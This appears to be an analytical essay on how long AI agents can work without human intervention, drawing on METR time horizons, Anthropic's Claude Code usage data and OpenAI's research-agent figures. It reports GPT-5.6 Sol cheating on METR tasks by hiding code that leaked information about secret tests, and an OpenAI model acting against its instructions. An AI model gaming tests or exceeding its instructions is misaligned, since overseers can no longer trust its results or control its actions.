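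Other agents did badly from the beginning. In a task that involved predicting which Reddit posts would become popular, agents tended to choose at the start how often to wake up and then stick to it. The typical interval changed by less than an hour from week to week. One agent built on Qwen-3.7-plus woke every 12 hours and scored 5.5 out of 100, while another run of the same model woke every six hours and scored 38. A third agent did nothing each time it woke.

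The first of these examples suggests that risk rises during a run, and the second suggests that it falls. The Haiku agent failed after a good week, so an early check would have wrongly reassured its user. A check on the second day would have revealed the Qwen agent's bad schedule, and a user who found a good schedule at that point could have expected it to last. With only three to six runs of each setup, the study can't show which pattern is more common. It found that, for every task, differences between repeated runs of the same agent accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or scaffold did.

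How the agent was woken had a large effect on drift. On two jobs that used a website, agents that chose how long to sleep sometimes skipped entire days, and agents started automatically on a fixed schedule did better. A small Gemini model got the daily digest right every time when it ran on a schedule. But on a forecasting job, scheduled agents woke more often and kept pushing their predictions toward certainty, which made the predictions worse. A schedule suits work that has to happen at known times, where it removes one decision the agent could get wrong.

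Bad early choices need a different remedy. Jin and colleagues started three copies of an agent at once, used the output of whichever had done best so far, and stopped the weaker copies on days 2 and 7. This raised the Reddit scores in every setup (from 23.9 to 32.1 for one Qwen agent, for instance) and the average cost by about 60%. Running three copies didn't consistently help with warnings about market-moving news, where agents hadn't shown the same early failures. Giving agents a daily record of their results helped less reliably, apparently because an agent could read that its strategy was failing and still continue with it.

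The method needs feedback within a day or two. A user whose agent is writing a research report would have to read drafts from all three copies of the agent on the second morning to rank them, so the agents wouldn't be running unattended.

### Slowing down and stopping early

An agent can also do less as a run goes on, even if it makes no serious mistake. In *Humanize MLE Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents for six hours on each of 75 machine-learning competitions, where an agent improves its entry by trying one experiment after another. In all six setups they tested with a single agent working alone, the average length of a response fell by 30% to 45% from the first two hours to hours three to five. The gains in score also shrank.

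Response length is a crude measure of effort, because an agent that already has a working solution may have less to write. Li and colleagues argue that the agent should be thinking harder by that stage, because the remaining improvements are more difficult to find. The later hours of a run were less productive, but it's unclear from the results how much of that was due to the agent and how much to the task, since a human competitor would also find most of the easy improvements early.

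To address this, they had two agents built on different models take turns in a shared workspace. Each agent ran at most five experiments before the other took over with a cleared context, and at the end one of them reviewed the candidates. Responses in the later hours were 86% as long as early ones, compared with 61% for the matching single agents. Pairs won medals more often than their member agents did alone, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clearing the context, because the pairs also had a final review and a second model with different strengths.

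The agents on the simulated island tended to idle after a few hours without a restart. They sometimes idled even with hourly restarts, answering one automatic message after another with a single full stop.

The most extreme form of slowing down is stopping early. This happened in half of the failed o1 runs that METR's researchers read, and on most long requests given to Claude Fable 5.1. Stopping early limits how much damage an agent can do, but a user who comes back after eight hours may find that the agent worked for only 40 minutes.

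An automatic instruction to continue restarts an agent that has given up, but it also restarts one that has finished. An agent with nothing useful left to do may do unnecessary work or start changing work that was already good. It's better to give the agent a condition it can check, such as a set of tests that must all pass, and restart it only while that condition is unmet.

Any of these remedies may stop helping when the model changes. Li and colleagues compared scaffolds specialised for machine-learning work with DeepSeek's standard scaffold on 16 of the competitions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a specialised scaffold called ScienceFlow won medals in 25% of attempts and the standard one in 17%. With the newer V4.1-Flash, ScienceFlow won medals in 69% and the standard scaffold in 77%, even though ScienceFlow had 24 hours per task and the standard scaffold had six. The sample is small, but an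 elaborate system of resets and reminders that made an older model reliable could make a newer one perform worse.

### How often to check

None of these experiments gives a hazard rate for a current agent on a long professional task, so a user has to choose how often to check on the agent without knowing whether its risk of failure rises or falls as the run goes on. A constant hazard rate is a reasonable starting assumption.

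Suppose she pauses the agent at regular intervals and checks its work. If the work is sound, she saves a checkpoint, a copy of the project that she can return to. If it isn't, she restores the last checkpoint and the agent starts again from there. Frequent checks waste time on pauses, and infrequent ones waste more work when something has gone wrong. Let c be the length of a check, M the average running time between fatal errors, and T the interval between checks. An error will on average occur about halfway through an interval, so it wastes about T/2 of work before the check. The share of time lost is roughly:

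c/T + T/(2M)

This is smallest when T = √(2cM). For the agent with a 12-hour horizon and a speed ratio of 4, M is 260 minutes. If a check takes 10 minutes, the best interval between checks is about 72 minutes. An automatic test that takes one minute should run about every 23 minutes.

At a given speed, the best interval between checks grows only with the square root of the agent's horizon. If the horizon becomes four times as long, the best interval doubles, from 72 minutes to 144. A user who quadrupled the interval instead would lose more time to spoiled work than she saved on checks.

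The calculation assumes that a check finds every error and that restoring the checkpoint undoes all the damage. A forgotten fact or a false note might pass several checks before it causes a visible problem. By then the recent checkpoints contain the error too, so she should keep some older ones. Restoring a folder also doesn't unsend an email or bring back a customer's deleted records. She needs the agent to ask her before it takes actions like those, however low its hazard rate is.

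She can also adjust the intervals for risks that change during the run. An extra check in the first few minutes is worthwhile because it can catch a misunderstood instruction or a bad schedule before the agent builds on it. After that, the evidence doesn't support lengthening the intervals just because the run has gone well so far. The Haiku agent, for example, had a perfect record for a week before it went to sleep.

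## How long agents run without intervention in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in each turn. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

Most turns take less than a minute. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Only the longest turns grew noticeably. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell to about 42. Anthropic suggests it may have fallen because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, notes that the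 figure recovered when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

A change in the longest 0.1% of turns shows little about ordinary use. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), so a turn of more than 45 minutes occurs in roughly one session in 250. Turn length barely changed at nearly every percentile below the 99th. Anthropic looks at the longest turns because they come from the most ambitious uses, and it thinks a steady flow of inexperienced new users keeps the other percentiles flat. That may be right, but users deciding how long to leave an agent alone can't assume that their own work resembles the top 0.1%.

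Turn duration also depends on how fast the model runs. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates text 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute turn spent entirely generating text would take 18 minutes in that mode, though the agent would do the same work with the same amount of help.

### Longer turns in spring 2026

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* gives later figures for Claude Code at companies that track their engineering teams with Jellyfish's software. In spring 2026, the median turn lasted one minute, the 99th percentile 27 minutes and the 99.9th percentile 94 minutes. One minute is the shortest duration Jellyfish's method can record, so its median is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile is about twice Anthropic's, but the two studies cover different users and define turns slightly differently, so growth may not explain the whole gap.

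Turns got longer for a while after a new model came out. The 99.9th percentile of turn length for Opus 4.7 started below that of Opus 4.6, rose above 150 minutes, and settled near 90 minutes by late April. That was similar to Opus 4.6, which had stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes.

Jellyfish looked at a small sample of the longest turns and concluded that agents on long runs probably aren't active the whole time. One agent had run for more than three hours while it waited for automated tests and other release checks to finish. Another was checking something every ten minutes and producing no output.

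It also says that long-running agents are more productive, because the longest 0.1% of turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of changes to a program) as turns below the 90th percentile. But the long turns each lasted at least 94 minutes, while more than half of the short ones lasted a minute, so the short turns probably produced several times as many commits per minute. Jellyfish's forecast uses METR's doubling time to predict that agents will be able to run for four hours on a single task by the end of 2026, which mistakenly treats the length of a task as a running time.

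### Why agents stop and why users interrupt

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
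| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A user could prevent some of these stops by supplying the passwords the agent will need and saying which approach she prefers before she walks away. The same agent would then probably run for longer. She might want to keep the stops for approval, since some may come just before an action she can't undo.

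Many interruptions happen for reasons other than a mistake by the agent. About 14% of interruptions came from users who had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves, and another 5% from users who had changed their minds about the job. Even the largest category includes both corrections and context the user had forgotten to give.

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of when it is unsure, but adds that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Counting questions can't show whether Claude asks at the right times, because the count leaves out the times when it should have asked and didn't.

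### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. A user who approves each one is present for the whole turn, however long it lasts. Users can also let the agent act without asking, and they do so more as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

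Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more input from anyone.

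A user who has turned off approvals may still be supervising the agent. If she watches it work and interrupts every eleventh turn, her sessions don't show what would have happened if the agent had run unattended.

Anthropic found a similar pattern among businesses that build their own agents on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on very simple tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the difference is that complex tasks can take thousands of actions, too many for a person to approve one by one.

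How much an agent does before returning to the user also depends on its instructions. The later Anthropic study, which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in the work. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the model and several other factors, each step up its five-point expertise scale came with about 9% more actions. Four steps compound to about 41% more actions, far less than the 140% in the raw figures.

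On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. When Claude also did most of the planning, it took about 16 actions per turn, twice as many as when the user controlled the details.

Both Anthropic studies leave out Claude Code runs that a script starts without a person at the keyboard. These runs are a substantial share of activity, according to the later study. They may well be the runs that people leave alone for longest, so the published figures probably understate how long agents run unattended.

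### Turn duration is not neglect time

Neglect time ends when an agent's performance falls below what the user will accept, but many turns end because the agent has finished. Treating the length of every turn as the agent's limit therefore underestimates how long it can be left alone. An agent that correctly completes a two-minute job can work for at least two minutes without help, and it might have managed two hours on a longer job.

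Suppose a user records ten turns:

| How the turn ended | Durations in minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finished | 5, 8, 12, 20, 45, 90 | 180 |
| The agent asked a question | 15, 30 | 45 |
| The user interrupted | 12, 30 | 42 |

The ten turns total 267 minutes, so the mean turn lasts about 27 minutes. Only four of them ended because the agent needed an answer or the user stepped in, which is one question or interruption per 67 minutes of work. If she counts only interruptions, there is one per 134 minutes.

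Dividing all the running time by the number of questions and interruptions gives an average of 67 minutes until one occurs, assuming the risk stays constant. Averaging only the four turns that ended in a question or an interruption gives 22 minutes, which is too low because it leaves out the three hours in which the agent worked and nothing went wrong. The 67-minute figure doesn't show whether the agent could work that long without a break, because most of these turns were much shorter and each began with fresh instructions.

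The user then has to decide which events to count. If one of the two interruptions corrected an error and the other came because she wanted to deploy the program herself, she might count only one correction in 267 minutes. She may also discover the next day that two of the six finished turns contained serious mistakes. If she counts those two turns along with the questions and interruptions, she gets six events, or one per 45 minutes. She could report anything from 27 minutes to more than four hours for the same ten turns.

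How long an agent runs without intervention also depends on the user, because a nervous user interrupts sooner. Robotics researchers found this when they timed people instead of leaving robots alone. Jellyfish's records also can't distinguish a user who stops the agent from one who adds helpful information.

This calculation isn't possible for Claude Code because it requires the mean turn length, and the figures above include the median, 45 seconds, but not the mean. Experienced users interrupt one turn in 11, and multiplying 11 by the median gives about eight minutes. That estimate is too low because a few very long turns can pull the mean far above the median.

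### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The first of its two main pieces of evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily between October and January. If better models were the only cause, you would expect turn length to jump with each release, so Anthropic thinks users were also learning to trust the product and giving it more ambitious work.

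Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Neither the smooth rise nor the figures from Anthropic's staff are strong evidence that much ability is going unused. People don't all switch to a new model on the same day, and Anthropic says it improves the product daily, so gains in capability could also produce a smooth rise. The staff figures are what you would expect if the agent had become better at hard tasks. Turns are also often short because the task is short. If a user asks what a function does and gets the answer in 45 seconds, trusting the agent more wouldn't make that turn longer.

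Anthropic also compares the 42-minute turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. It warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is based on how long tasks take humans while the turns are measured in clock time, and because METR's tests involve no human interaction and no real consequences. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't attempt to reason across the two measures, but in the main text it says that together they suggest people give models less latitude than they can handle.

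The overhang looks smaller after a rough conversion from running time to human work time. If Opus 4.5 works four times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of running time corresponds to 2 hours 48 minutes of human work. METR's curve predicts a success rate of about 58% on a task of that length. A user who accepts 50% could let the agent run for about 72 minutes. But Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is 27 minutes of human work, or about seven minutes of running time, so for a user who needs 80%, the longest turns already go well past what the agent does reliably.

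A turn may be only one part of a task, so the conversion is approximate. Still, there may be a large overhang for people who can easily discard bad work and none for others.

### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) comes closer to what a supervisor wants to know, because it covers whether tasks succeeded as well as whether anyone stepped in. OpenAI ran an AI classifier on its researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would take a human and judged the result. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

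Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months of data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An agent that usually succeeds when help is available can therefore succeed much less often without it. For example, if agents succeed on 60% of these tasks and have help in 55% of those successes, they succeed without help on only 27% of the tasks.

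The share of tasks with interventions doesn't show how many of them would have failed without one. A researcher might step in to rescue a failing run or to try a better experiment. But OpenAI says agents still need significant steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks.

The success rate without help had risen considerably by October, but it still varied by the kind of work. TechRadar gives estimates for August to October of 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It adds that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A task that an agent finishes without intervention may therefore still need substantial human work afterward.

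OpenAI's agents also ran for much longer in total. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human work. By October, the average researcher ran agents for 5.7 eight-hour days, or about 46 hours, every calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This was 11 times as much as in May and equivalent to nearly two agents running continuously.

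The total doesn't show how long any agent ran without help, because 46 one-hour runs and two 23-hour runs add up to the same number. Two-thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once at their peak. Most of the METR staff in the earlier transcript study averaged between one and one and a half, but comparing peaks with averages exaggerates the difference. OpenAI's September figures for agents running at once also included subagents, which an agent starts by itself to handle part of its job.

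### A 15-minute horizon at OpenAI

OpenAI's September chart groups tasks by how long they would take a human. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam used it to estimate the task length at which success without help fell to 80%. His estimate was roughly 15 minutes for the first seven months of 2026, and similar for July alone. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours, 12 times as long.

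The chart's first group contains tasks of less than 15 minutes, and agents completed 86% of them without intervention. The success rate should therefore fall to 80% at a task length near 15 minutes or a little beyond. The exact point depends on how long the tasks in the group typically were.

The slope from OpenAI's later data, about 0.46, gives a rough check on the 80% horizon of 15 minutes read from the chart. At that slope, success falls from 86% to 80% when tasks become 1.9 times as long. The 80% horizon would then be about 14 minutes if the typical task in the first group took a person seven and a half minutes, under eight minutes if it took four, and about 19 minutes if it took ten. The slope comes from much longer tasks in a different month, so it can only check the rough size of the estimate, but 15 minutes is a fair reading of the chart.

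The 15 minutes is harder to interpret. Like METR's horizons, it refers to how long the work would take a human, so an agent that works four times as fast would finish it in less than four minutes. The measurement also treats a task as a failure if someone steps in, even if the agent then succeeds. In METR's tests nobody can step in, so an agent that gets stuck halfway may still recover and pass. At OpenAI, an impatient researcher could step in before the agent recovers, which would lower the measured horizon.

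The two measures may also be based on different people's working times. METR times outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison of the two groups. OpenAI doesn't say whose time its classifier estimated. If it estimated the time of a researcher who knows the code well, 15 minutes would correspond to between 75 minutes and four and a half hours for an outsider. METR's three hours falls within that range, so this difference alone could explain the whole gap.

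Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain. Some of his comparisons do show much larger gaps, but those use forecasts or extrapolations in place of METR's measurements. In September, he predicted an 80% horizon of about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which METR hadn't measured, from its score on a general index of AI capabilities. That would be 44 times OpenAI's figure.

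In November, after OpenAI updated its data and methods, Naam estimated its 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. His estimate is higher than OpenAI's own data imply because he allowed for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He estimated about nine minutes for Google, which had published a similar chart for a single period. Finding such short times at two companies with different agents makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of OpenAI's classifier, though the Google figure could have the same problem with whose hours count.

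Anthropic has published a chart of Claude's role in the company's research. According to Naam, it shows that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks and completed none autonomously. Claude may still be able to finish some tasks alone, since Anthropic may have chosen to keep a person involved in all of its research.

OpenAI's 15 minutes is probably a better starting point than METR's three hours for someone who wants to leave an agent alone with messy work in a codebase she knows well. OpenAI's data come from people doing their ordinary work, and she can estimate how long a job would take her more easily than how long it would take a stranger. The 15-minute figure applies only if she needs 80% success without any help. If she is willing to answer occasional questions, she can give the agent much longer jobs.

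### Runs of a day or more

Companies have also reported individual runs far longer than any of these averages. The best known is Anthropic's claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran for 30 hours. That figure is a running time. To treat it as a neglect time, you would need to know how often someone stepped in, how anyone checked the result, and how much of the job was left at the end.

If the 30 hours went into one task whose parts all depended on each other, and Sonnet 4.5 worked four times as fast as a person, the task would take a person 120 hours. That is about six doublings above the model's 113-minute horizon. With a slope of 0.5, the predicted chance of success is about 5%. METR has no tasks anywhere near that long, so this figure is only illustrative. But a success that far above the horizon would suggest that the work was easier to split up than METR's tasks, that tests or people caught mistakes,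 or that the company, which has an obvious reason to announce successes and leave out failures, reported the best of many attempts.

Some of the help an agent gets during a long run can be automatic. For example, the agents on the simulated island relied on hourly restarts and automatic messages to keep going for 30 hours, and neither required anyone to be present.

People also point to two long software projects, Anthropic's C compiler and a port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Both suit a long unattended run because the correct result is defined more completely than in most jobs, so an agent can use tests to find many of its own mistakes. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can execute, so a test can compile existing software and check whether it works. A port moves an existing program to another language or system, and the original shows what the new version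 should do.

The person who chooses and sets up the tests is still supervising the agent, but in advance. If the agent spends a day making the wrong tests pass, the main problem is the choice of tests rather than her absence that day. The tests may also miss things she cares about. A compiler can pass every test and still produce slow programs, and a port can behave correctly but be so badly organised that nobody wants to maintain it. METR's reviewers found smaller problems of this kind in changes they rejected, even though those changes had passed all the original developers' tests.

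A project can also last much longer than the agent ever runs without supervision. An agent could work on a compiler for two weeks in hundreds of separate sessions, with someone reading the results each morning and deciding what comes next. The longest stretch without supervision would then be one night.

The most important omission from reports of long runs may be what the agent did besides the task. In 2026, OpenAI restricted a long-running internal model after it acted against its instructions. A success rate does not measure such behavior, so a report of a 30-hour run should include any actions the agent took outside its instructions, even if the finished program works.

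## How quickly the estimates go out of date

In December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. The model's abilities haven't changed, so the figure still describes it about as well as it did then. But developers have since released several stronger models, so the figure is a poor guide to an agent started today.

METR may also revise a model's published horizon after finding a mistake or adding new tasks. These revisions have usually been small compared with the growth from one generation of models to the next.

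### Doubling times

The doubling time is the time in which the best measured time horizon doubles. If a figure is m months old and the doubling time is d months, the best agent available now should have a horizon longer by a factor of about:

2^(m/d)

The result depends heavily on d, and the published values of d depend on which years go into the calculation:

| Data | Doubling time | Factor after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
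|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original paper, 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| METR's January 2026 table, models since 2024 | 89 days | 2.0 | 4.1 | 17 |
| Later readings in 2026 | about 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |

The values differ mainly because growth sped up around 2024. The same January table from METR gives about 196 days over the full series since 2019, more than twice the 89 days for the shorter window. The shorter window is more relevant to current models, but it contains few of them, and METR had re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for that table. The four-month figure, which appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and in Newsroom America's account of the chart, seems the safest of the three to use for now.

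*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January release, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's November 2026 update also gave a doubling time of 3.6 months. If this second-hand figure is right, the slowdown hadn't started by then.

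Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons they are calculated from. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even when the horizon estimates more than doubled. If METR rated every task at twice its true length, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same.

An error that affects only the long tasks is more serious. Suppose the best horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the eight-hour tasks really take a person four hours, there were only two doublings, one every six months. Thomas Kwa reports in his note for METR that Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, suggested such an error might explain the apparent acceleration in 2025, because METR hasn't timed people on most of its longest tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out a related problem,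 that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

The doubling time may also be changing. METR investigated Anthropic's internal research and found that the company's models had improved on a general capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. This doesn't justify halving the four-month doubling time, because the measurements behind it already include part of that period and the index covers only one company's models, including some that nobody outside the company can use. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's faster pace came from catching up with its competitors.

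Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. In his note, Kwa stands by the original paper's projection that agents would reach a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in 2030. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, can finish tasks of about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, reaching 167 hours would take about two more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in the spring of 2027.

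### Growth at 80% reliability

METR says that its 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), puts the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Over a longer period the growth looks slower. Naam describes a rise from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which works out at a doubling roughly every six months. (METR's own figure for Mythos Preview is 3 hours and 6 minutes, which barely changes the result.)

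The growth from one model to the next was much less even. Before GPT-5, the best 80% horizon was 20 minutes, as tdko notes. GPT-5 raised it to 25 minutes in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max raised it to 32 in November. Opus 4.5, added in December, reached only 27. By February 2026, the best was Claude Opus 4.6's, at about 70 minutes. A user who needed 80% reliability could still have relied on GPT-5's figure in November with little error, but three months later it was too low by a factor of nearly three.

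Some of this unevenness probably comes from METR fitting a separate slope for each model. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon would have to grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon. The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes also contributes, because a small gain in ability can double an 80% horizon that falls in that range.

### Revisions to old figures

When METR moved to its larger task suite in January 2026, Opus 4.5's horizon rose 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. GPT-5's rose 56%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but those were very wide. Opus 4.5's interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

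On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would put Opus 4.5 at about 256 minutes, below its first estimate.

With a four-month doubling time, the January change in Opus 4.5's horizon equals less than three weeks of progress, a 20% cut equals about six weeks, and GPT-5's revision equals two and a half months. If a figure is a year old, its age therefore matters far more than any of these revisions.

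Some possible revisions are larger. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR found that leaving them out reduces Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to about seven. The drop is due to the model's high scores on the RE-Bench research problems, which seem legitimate to METR. Correcting for errors in the human completion times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by another 30% or so, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Kwa says errors in comparisons between models are somewhat smaller than errors in the horizons themselves, but they are still too large for a 10% or 20% difference between two models to matter to a user.

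### Waiting for a measurement

A time horizon estimate is already some weeks old when METR publishes it. In theory, the thousand or so runs for a new model take about a day, but equipment fails and tasks need repairs, so METR has to restart some runs. Then it has to look for cheating and check that the model had enough tokens to work with. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

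A model can take weeks to appear on METR's chart. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and METR added it 15 days later. METR evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview in March and added it on 8 May. In the formula, m should therefore start from the model's release rather than the date on the chart.

Many models never get a time-horizon estimate. In the summer of 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it hadn't measured. METR publishes an estimate for a public model once it has one it is confident in, but its capacity is limited, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

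When Nguyen and Fithian analysed the data from METR's chart in October, the last model on it was still Mythos Preview. METR's next update, by Kinniment and colleagues, came on 20 November, more than six months after the last new point. If the best horizon doubled every four months, it would have roughly tripled in that time. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra three days before the update, according to IBTimes UK, so METR wouldn't normally have had time to measure that model unless it had access before the launch.

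Someone who runs a model METR hasn't measured has to estimate its horizon from other evidence. Naam describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the index, so a model that scores ten points higher than a measured one should have a horizon four times as long. This is at best a guide to how the model would do on METR's tasks, and Naam argues that the results bear little resemblance to real work.

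### Running out of long tasks

METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has few tasks that long. Estimating a 50% horizon requires tasks the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. If an agent passes most of the longest tasks, the point where its success rate falls to 50% is beyond the range of the data, so the estimate depends on the slope of the fitted curve.

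Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of 16-hour tasks and the suite contains nothing longer. Its 50% horizon is 79 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 177 hours with a slope of 0.4. Both slopes are close to ones that METR's published figures imply, and choosing between them would require longer tasks. METR gave only a lower limit of 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

The old suite could give usable 80% horizons for longer, until about the beginning of 2027. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, which would have to double about 2.4 times to reach 16 hours. At 4.2 months per doubling, that would take ten months.

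The longer tasks in METR's November update let it measure longer horizons, but METR still needs to know how long each task takes a person. Paying several professionals to spend a few weeks each on the same task is expensive, and if METR estimates the times instead, any errors directly affect the horizons it reports for the best models. METR says in the update's title that measurement is getting harder.

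### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published three figures for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said that none of them was a robust measurement. Sol often cheated. In some runs, for example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. METR's result depended on what it did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
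|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At a four-month doubling time, that gap is a year and a half of progress. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

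The 11.3-hour estimate is the most relevant one for a user who wants to leave Sol alone, since a run that cheats doesn't give her what she asked for. It may still underestimate what Sol can do, because some of the runs that cheated might have succeeded honestly, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't significantly ahead of the other leading models. That is probably right, but METR used the trend to interpret the measurement, so its conclusion can't also be used to test whether the trend continued.

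### Whether neglect time changes as fast

The best interval between checks grows with the square root of the time between fatal errors. If horizons double every four months, the time a user can leave her agent alone would therefore double only every eight months, even if everything else stayed the same. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon and checks that take ten minutes, six months of progress would multiply the horizon by 2.8 but lengthen the interval only from 72 minutes to about two hours.

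Neglect time is measured in clock time, and new models often finish tasks sooner. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on long professional assignments while generating 22% fewer tokens. At the same server speed, generating that output would take about a fifth less time. If an agent's horizon doubles and it also works twice as fast, it will run for as long as before but do twice as much work.

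Records of actual use don't show a single rate of growth. The longest Claude Code turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, while the median barely changed. OpenAI's figures for its own research come closer to measuring neglect time because they count only tasks that agents finish without help. If you fit METR's type of curve to OpenAI's success rates for March and October 2026, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 15.

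The 80% figures lie far outside the data, but they agree with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. It seems quite possible that agents are rapidly getting better at hard research tasks but still fail a persistent share of easy ones, perhaps because of vague requests or missing access. If so, people who can tolerate failures would need to update their expectations every few months, while those who can't could still use their expectations from last spring.

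A neglect time measured on bug fixes will probably become outdated sooner than one measured on choosing research directions. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and Newsroom America reports that models still lag on tasks that need judgment.

A new model can even shorten the neglect time. Sol, for example, was highly capable but cheated unusually often. If a user considers the neglect time over once an agent acts outside its instructions, she might have to watch such a model more closely than the weaker one it replaced. Her trust also takes time to adjust. If she learned from the old agent which jobs needed watching, she may check the new one too often on work it does well and too rarely where it has a new weakness.

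### What to measure again

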